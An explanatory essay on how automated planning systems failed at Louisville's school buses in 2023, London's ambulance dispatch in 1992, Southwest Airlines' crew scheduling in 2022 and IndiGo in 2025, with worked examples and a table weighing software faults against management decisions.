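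Investigators also can't rerun the day without the software, and they rely on witnesses who know how it ended. A school district in Louisville, Kentucky, hired the consulting firm Prismatic Services to investigate why its bus service failed in August 2023. *An Assessment of the Transportation Program and the Transportation Activities* notes that few staff had kept written records of meetings or of the reasons for decisions, and that some feared retaliation for talking.

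### More runs for fewer drivers in Louisville

The district made three changes on 9 August 2023, the first day of the school year. It gave families in the west of the city the choice of a school near home, while letting current students stay at their more distant schools. It spread start times over the morning so each bus could make more runs. It also adopted new routes from AlphaRoute, a company whose software plans bus routes and school hours.

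The district was short of drivers and wanted fewer routes. It ran 770 routes in 2021–22, and AlphaRoute's July 2023 plan used 567 buses. But the new school choices increased the need for buses, by about 100 routes according to one internal estimate. Drivers had usually made two runs each morning and afternoon. Under the new plan, most made at least three, so a delay on the first run could affect more schools.

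AlphaRoute had asked the district how much time to allow for each part of a run, and then noted tighter figures of its own.

| Setting | District's answer | AlphaRoute's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each stop | "60?" seconds | 30 seconds |
| Extra time for each student | "10?" seconds | 5 seconds |
| Arrival before the opening bell | "15–20?" minutes | 5 minutes |
| Wait at a school before the next run | Probably 5–10 minutes | 5 minutes |

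The question marks are the district's. Prismatic thinks they probably mean that the district's representative didn't know the figures then in use. For a run with 15 stops and 45 students, the district's figures allow 22.5 minutes for stopping and boarding, while AlphaRoute's allow just over 11. If the district's guesses were right, a bus that made three such runs would need about 34 minutes more than planned, even without a traffic jam or a lost driver.

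The district had also said that buses could drop students off up to 40 minutes before school or collect them up to 40 minutes after it ended. Some staff believed they had told AlphaRoute to use this allowance only in exceptional cases, but AlphaRoute applied it widely. Unless someone adds a penalty for using an allowance, an optimiser will use it even for a small improvement in the plan. In almost a quarter of afternoon bus assignments, one bus served two or more schools with the same dismissal time, so it couldn't be at every school when classes ended.

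On 9 August, 45% of recorded arrivals at schools with the earliest main start time, 7:40, came after the bell. At schools that started at 9:40, 82% did. Delays building up from run to run would produce this pattern, although the GPS records may include some false readings from buses only passing nearby. In the afternoon, 16% of recorded arrivals came more than 45 minutes after dismissal. The last children got home at about 10 p.m., and the district then closed its schools for several days.

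Buses were still arriving late in January 2024, after drivers had had time to learn their routes. Prismatic's staff watched morning arrivals at 12 schools that month, and at ten of them at least one bus came after school had started. The new plan can't account for all the lateness, because buses had often been late under the old routes too. In Prismatic's survey, 77% of principals said that some buses were typically missing at dismissal time in 2022–23, compared with 95% in December 2023. Still, two-thirds of principals described the situation as much worse than the year before.

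### The dispute over added stops and delivery dates

AlphaRoute sent a team to Louisville on 12 August. The company then announced that 5,000 stops had appeared in the system since it delivered its final routes. It said that some travel times didn't reflect the new stops, and that nobody had adjusted later trips by the same buses.

The number of stops did rise, from 33,363 to 38,389, or about 15%. However, Prismatic Services found that many of the new stops corrected gaps in AlphaRoute's plan. An estimated 3,000 were morning and afternoon stops for about 1,500 students who had kept their old schools but had been given no stop at all. About 1,250 more were for students who had only a morning or only an afternoon stop, and 200 were for two schools that the plan had almost entirely left out. With smaller groups, such as missing stops at day-care centres, Prismatic's estimates total 5,018, close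 to the 5,026 stops added. The match is less conclusive because some students may belong to more than one group. Neither the company nor the district could say how many stops staff had added for each reason.

AlphaRoute may still be right that the times were out of date. Staff at the bus garages estimated the extra minutes by hand, using Google Maps or Waze, and had received little training in AlphaRoute's software. A student's morning and afternoon buses could come from different garages, and staff who added a stop could not easily find out which other garage to tell.

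Spread evenly, 2,500 extra morning stops would add four or five stops per bus. If each took two minutes (an invented figure), they would add about nine minutes. That is enough to make a tightly scheduled bus late, but it would not explain the longest delays unless most of the extra stops fell on a few buses.

The two sides also gave different accounts of when the routes were final. The district had expected to review most routes in March and those for special education in May. According to Prismatic's timeline, AlphaRoute delivered initial routes on 10 July and final ones on about 17 July, just over three weeks before school began. In its announcement, AlphaRoute said it delivered the final routes in early July, but one of its representatives told Prismatic that the company had intended the 17 July routes to be only about 80% complete. The agreement between the district and AlphaRoute set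 no delivery dates.

District staff said that they had expected AlphaRoute to include stop changes for about 17,000 students, and that they had no time to check every run. But the district also kept changing its data while AlphaRoute was drawing routes, since half of the applications for school places arrived between May and August. Staff and AlphaRoute argued that few districts had such a complicated bus system, but Prismatic compared Louisville with other districts and disagreed.

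People who knew the buses saw problems before the first day. The coordinators who normally draw the routes had little part in the planning, which some staff said was because the coordinators lacked experience or wouldn't be objective. When the coordinators saw the routes in mid-July, they found runs that were too long and students without stops, and they worked 35 days in a row to correct them. Of the principals who answered the survey, 77% recalled having many concerns when they first saw their routes, but they answered months after the failure, which may have affected their memories. Better evidence comes from a document, available to district leaders several days before 9 August, that listed more than 70 schools where they should expect buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late.

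A smaller launch might have revealed these faults with less disruption. The district had planned to change start times at a few schools in August 2022, but decided instead to make all three changes a year later. Drivers received route sheets of 30 pages or more instead of about 12, and had no extra time to practise.

### How wrong positions slowed London's ambulances

The London Ambulance Service also changed its operation across London at once, on Monday 26 October 1992. For months, staff had used a new dispatch computer alongside paper records, and a person in each of three divisions had made the final choice of ambulance. From 7 a.m. that day, the control room managed London as a single area, used only the ambulances the computer proposed and kept no paper backup.

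The computer learned where each ambulance was from a location system in the vehicle, and whether it was free from buttons that the crew pressed. It needed almost perfect information on both. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) describes what happened when it didn't get it:

1. Radio blind spots, overloaded channels, faulty equipment and missed button presses gave the computer wrong information about some ambulances. Sometimes a crew took a different vehicle from the one it had logged on to.
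2. The computer sent two ambulances to one patient, or sent one from further away than necessary.
3. Calls that a crew had already dealt with went back on the waiting list. Missing updates also produced exception messages, which staff had to resolve by hand, and unresolved messages produced more messages.
4. The lists grew until items scrolled off the top of the screen. The computer slowed down, and staff took longer to find each ambulance.
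5. Patients who were still waiting rang again, so new callers waited longer for an answer. On 26 October, the average ringing time peaked at about ten minutes.
6. Frustrated crews made more mistakes with the buttons, which gave the computer still more wrong information.

A small overload can grow quickly in such a loop. Suppose 110 exception messages arrive each hour and staff can handle 100. Without the loop, 40 messages would be waiting after four hours. If each message left over at the end of an hour also produced another in the next, 150 would be waiting. The inquiry team reports that staff at one point cleared the whole queue to speed up the computer, which probably left more patients without an ambulance.

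Two days later, the British health secretary told the House of Commons that "exceptional circumstances" had caused the failure (Hansard, 1992). The inquiry team found that the service had carried fewer patients than October's daily average on both days. After the team adjusted for repeat calls, the number of calls was only 6% above average, so most of the apparent surge came from the failure itself.

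In the weeks before the launch, the software had worked in the same way and had many of the same faults, but staff had been able to correct its records and override its choices. On 26 October, they were sitting in new places, away from the colleagues with whom they used to solve problems, and had no paper to consult. This suggests that tolerable errors led to a breakdown because staff could no longer correct them. However, the managers changed about eight things at once, so comparing the two periods can't show which change mattered most.

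From the afternoon of 27 October, the service went back to using the computer for taking calls, while staff chose the ambulances. This worked reasonably well for a week, with the help of extra call takers. Then, shortly after 2 a.m. on 4 November, the computer stopped. Three weeks earlier, a programmer had left in some code that used up a little memory every time an ambulance set out. The inquiry team thought ordinary testing would probably have missed this fault, as it had missed the timing error in Remote Agent. A second computer should have taken over, but nobody had tested whether it would while the service was using printers. Staff listened to the call recordings to make sure they had not missed any callers, then returned to paper, and they could cope because it was a quiet time of night.

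Most of the companies that considered bidding for the system questioned its timetable, but the service said it wasn't negotiable. Minutes from June 1991 record that the project was planned to take six months, while similar projects took about 18. In a March 1992 review, the service's systems manager recommended testing the communications under full load, but the review never reached the board. On the day of the launch, 81 reported faults remained open. The service had graded two of them as severely degrading service and 44 as causing a poorer service to patients.

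Managers had repeatedly blamed ambulance crews for misusing the system. The inquiry team found only circumstantial evidence of this, and concluded that misuse would have been just one of many causes. It also noted that no coroner's court had found that a late ambulance caused a death, although newspapers had reported such deaths.

### Southwest's crews and the software that looked ahead

Unlike the planning arrangements in London and Louisville, which were new, Southwest Airlines' crew software had been in use for years when a winter storm hit the United States in December 2022. The airline cancelled 16,900 flights over 11 days and stranded more than two million passengers, ch-aviation reports. Other airlines recovered from the same storm, according to WPR, so the weather can't fully explain Southwest's cancellations.

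The official record is of limited help in finding the rest, because the case concerned how Southwest treated its customers, including slow refunds and notices that some passengers never received. The US government fined Southwest $140 million in 2023, in an order that the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2025) later amended. Fortune (2023) reports that Southwest disputed many of the findings and said it agreed to the order to settle the matter. The evidence about crew planning comes mainly from the airline's executives and the pilots' union, who each had an interest in where the blame fell.

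Southwest used one program, nicknamed the Baker, to reroute aircraft and passengers, and another, SkySolver, to reassign crews. Murray (2023) told the US Senate on behalf of the pilots' union, in *Written Testimony of Captain Casey Murray*, that the Baker took little account of crews. It could therefore produce a recovery plan for flights that had no one to fly them. SkySolver also assigned pilots and flight attendants separately, and its results could conflict with the Baker's.

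Travel Weekly's *Did an unrealistic schedule precede Southwest's meltdown?* gives the account of Andrew Watterson, the airline's chief operating officer. The storm was worse and more widespread than Southwest had expected, so the airline cancelled many flights shortly before departure. There were too many late cancellations for SkySolver to keep up with, and Southwest couldn't properly reassign crew members because the program hadn't recorded earlier changes to their schedules.

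In an invented example, a pilot is in Denver, due to fly to Phoenix at noon and on to Dallas at 4 p.m. The airline cancels the noon flight at 11:30. If nobody updates her record, the software will still treat her as available in Phoenix at 4 p.m. Its new plan may be valid under the planning model, but it is useless because the Dallas flight has no pilot.

Even a modest share of wrong crew records can spoil a recovery plan, because a flight needs a complete crew. Suppose each flight needs five people and each person's record has a 90% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, all five records will be right for only 59% of flights. Crews often travel together, so their records may all be wrong at once, in which case more than 59% of flights would have a complete crew. But a program can't avoid the affected flights if it can't identify the wrong records.

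Schedulers then had to trace crews by telephone, much as London's staff had to resolve exception messages. Murray reports that crew members spent hours on hold, so the airline learned where they were even later. By 24 December, the scheduling department had told flight dispatchers it could take no more enquiries. Between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots a day travelled as passengers, and the airline flew 517 empty aircraft to get planes and crews back into position.

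On 26 December, Southwest cut its flights by more than half until the 29th. Murray argues that this separated even more crews from their aircraft, because the airline cancelled flights it considered to have no crew instead of having dispatchers check who was available. But the smaller schedule gave staff fewer new changes to record, which may have helped them catch up. The testimony doesn't compare the cut with a more selective one.

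Murray also says that very few of the cancelled flights lacked a captain and first officer at the time of cancellation. This gives only limited support to the union's claim that Southwest had enough pilots but couldn't use them, because a pilot listed for a flight might have been in another city, and the union itself complained that the lists were wrong. The number of pilots travelling as passengers is better evidence.

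The executives described the software's role differently. Watterson told staff on the night of 26 December that the airline had aircraft available but its technology couldn't match crews to them, so schedulers were using pencil and paper. A month later, the chief executive, Bob Jordan, told investors that processes and technology "generally worked as designed", as Huff reports. In February he said the software had been working on problems that were already in the past, but that the storm, not the technology, had caused the failure.

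These statements are compatible, because a program can work as designed and still be unable to do what an organisation needs in a crisis. London's inquiry team similarly concluded that on 26 and 27 October the computer had done what its designers intended, but that much of the design was fatally flawed. Other airlines also used SkySolver, and Murray says they did so without trouble during the storm. This suggests that Southwest's other software, its procedures and the number of late cancellations also contributed to the failure.

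Southwest had some warning. In October 2021, a similar breakdown led to more than 2,200 cancellations and cost it $75 million. In November 2022, Murray said on a podcast that the airline was one thunderstorm or router failure away from a complete meltdown. The earlier breakdown made his warning harder to dismiss, although his union had issued warnings since 2014 and could sometimes be right by chance. Jordan himself told reporters that month that the airline's growth had outpaced its tools.

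### IndiGo and rosters without spare crew

The Indian airline IndiGo cancelled large numbers of flights in December 2025, after the introduction of new limits on pilots' working hours. India's aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation, blamed poor preparation for the new limits, weak software support and operations that the airline had optimised too tightly.

A tightly optimised schedule can fail without a software fault. Suppose an airline has 100 pilots who can each fly 60 hours a month, giving it 6,000 hours, and its timetable needs 5,800. If a new rule cuts each pilot's limit to 55 hours, the airline has only 5,500 hours and must cancel about 5% of its flying or find more pilots. Planning software with the correct limits could show the shortage months ahead but couldn't remove it. Software with the old limits would produce rosters that pilots could not legally fly.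 The regulator's criticism of software support doesn't establish how much of the disruption came from a pilot shortage and how much from faulty rosters. Its criticism of preparation applies to managers, who decide how many pilots to employ and how many flights to schedule.

### Causes in the planner and causes in management

In the table, "planner" means the software, its planning model and its settings, and "management" means how the organisation staffed, tested, introduced and supervised the planner. IndiGo is not in the table because the regulator's three broad criticisms don't cover most of the rows, although they clearly include a lack of slack.

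| Cause | Louisville | London | Southwest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or out-of-date data | Both: students left out, late school applications | Both: wrong vehicle records, overloaded radio | Both: unrecorded crew changes, jammed telephones |
| Lack of slack | Both: short stop times, too few drivers | Management: too few call takers | Management: growth beyond what its tools could handle |
| Late changes without recalculation | Management: stops added by hand | Planner: trouble handling swapped vehicles | Planner: aircraft changes that ignored crews |
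| Untested launch | Management | Management | Not a cause |
| Ignored staff or outside advice | Management | Management | Management, according to the union |
| No adequate fallback | Management: old routes didn't fit new school hours | Management: untested backup, no paper | Management: pencil and paper |

Some of these labels are debatable. AlphaRoute's software used a five-minute margin before the opening bell, but a person chose that figure, and the district's managers approved new school hours without seeing a full set of routes. One way to assign a cause is to ask who could have removed it. AlphaRoute could have changed the margin within minutes, but only the district could have hired more drivers or postponed the launch.

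Management appears in the table more often than the planner, but counting entries doesn't show which causes did the most harm. Investigators can read minutes and interview managers more easily than they can run old software on the same day's data with one setting changed. The London and Louisville inquiries were also partly about management from the start. In London, the software's need for near-perfect information appears in only two cells, but it started the whole chain of errors.

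The same cause can also require different remedies. More telephone staff would have helped London answer its callers and Southwest find its crews, but Southwest would still have needed someone to enter each crew's location into a program that had fallen behind, or to match crews to aircraft by hand.

Staff can handle only a limited amount of work by hand. London's staff could return to paper at 2 a.m., when few people were calling, but Southwest's schedulers had to work by hand for a national airline during the Christmas holidays. If 20 schedulers each need ten minutes to find and reassign a crew, 1,000 crews will take them more than eight hours, and more flights will have changed by then. An airline of that size therefore also needs a smaller timetable, prepared in advance, that its staff can run by hand.
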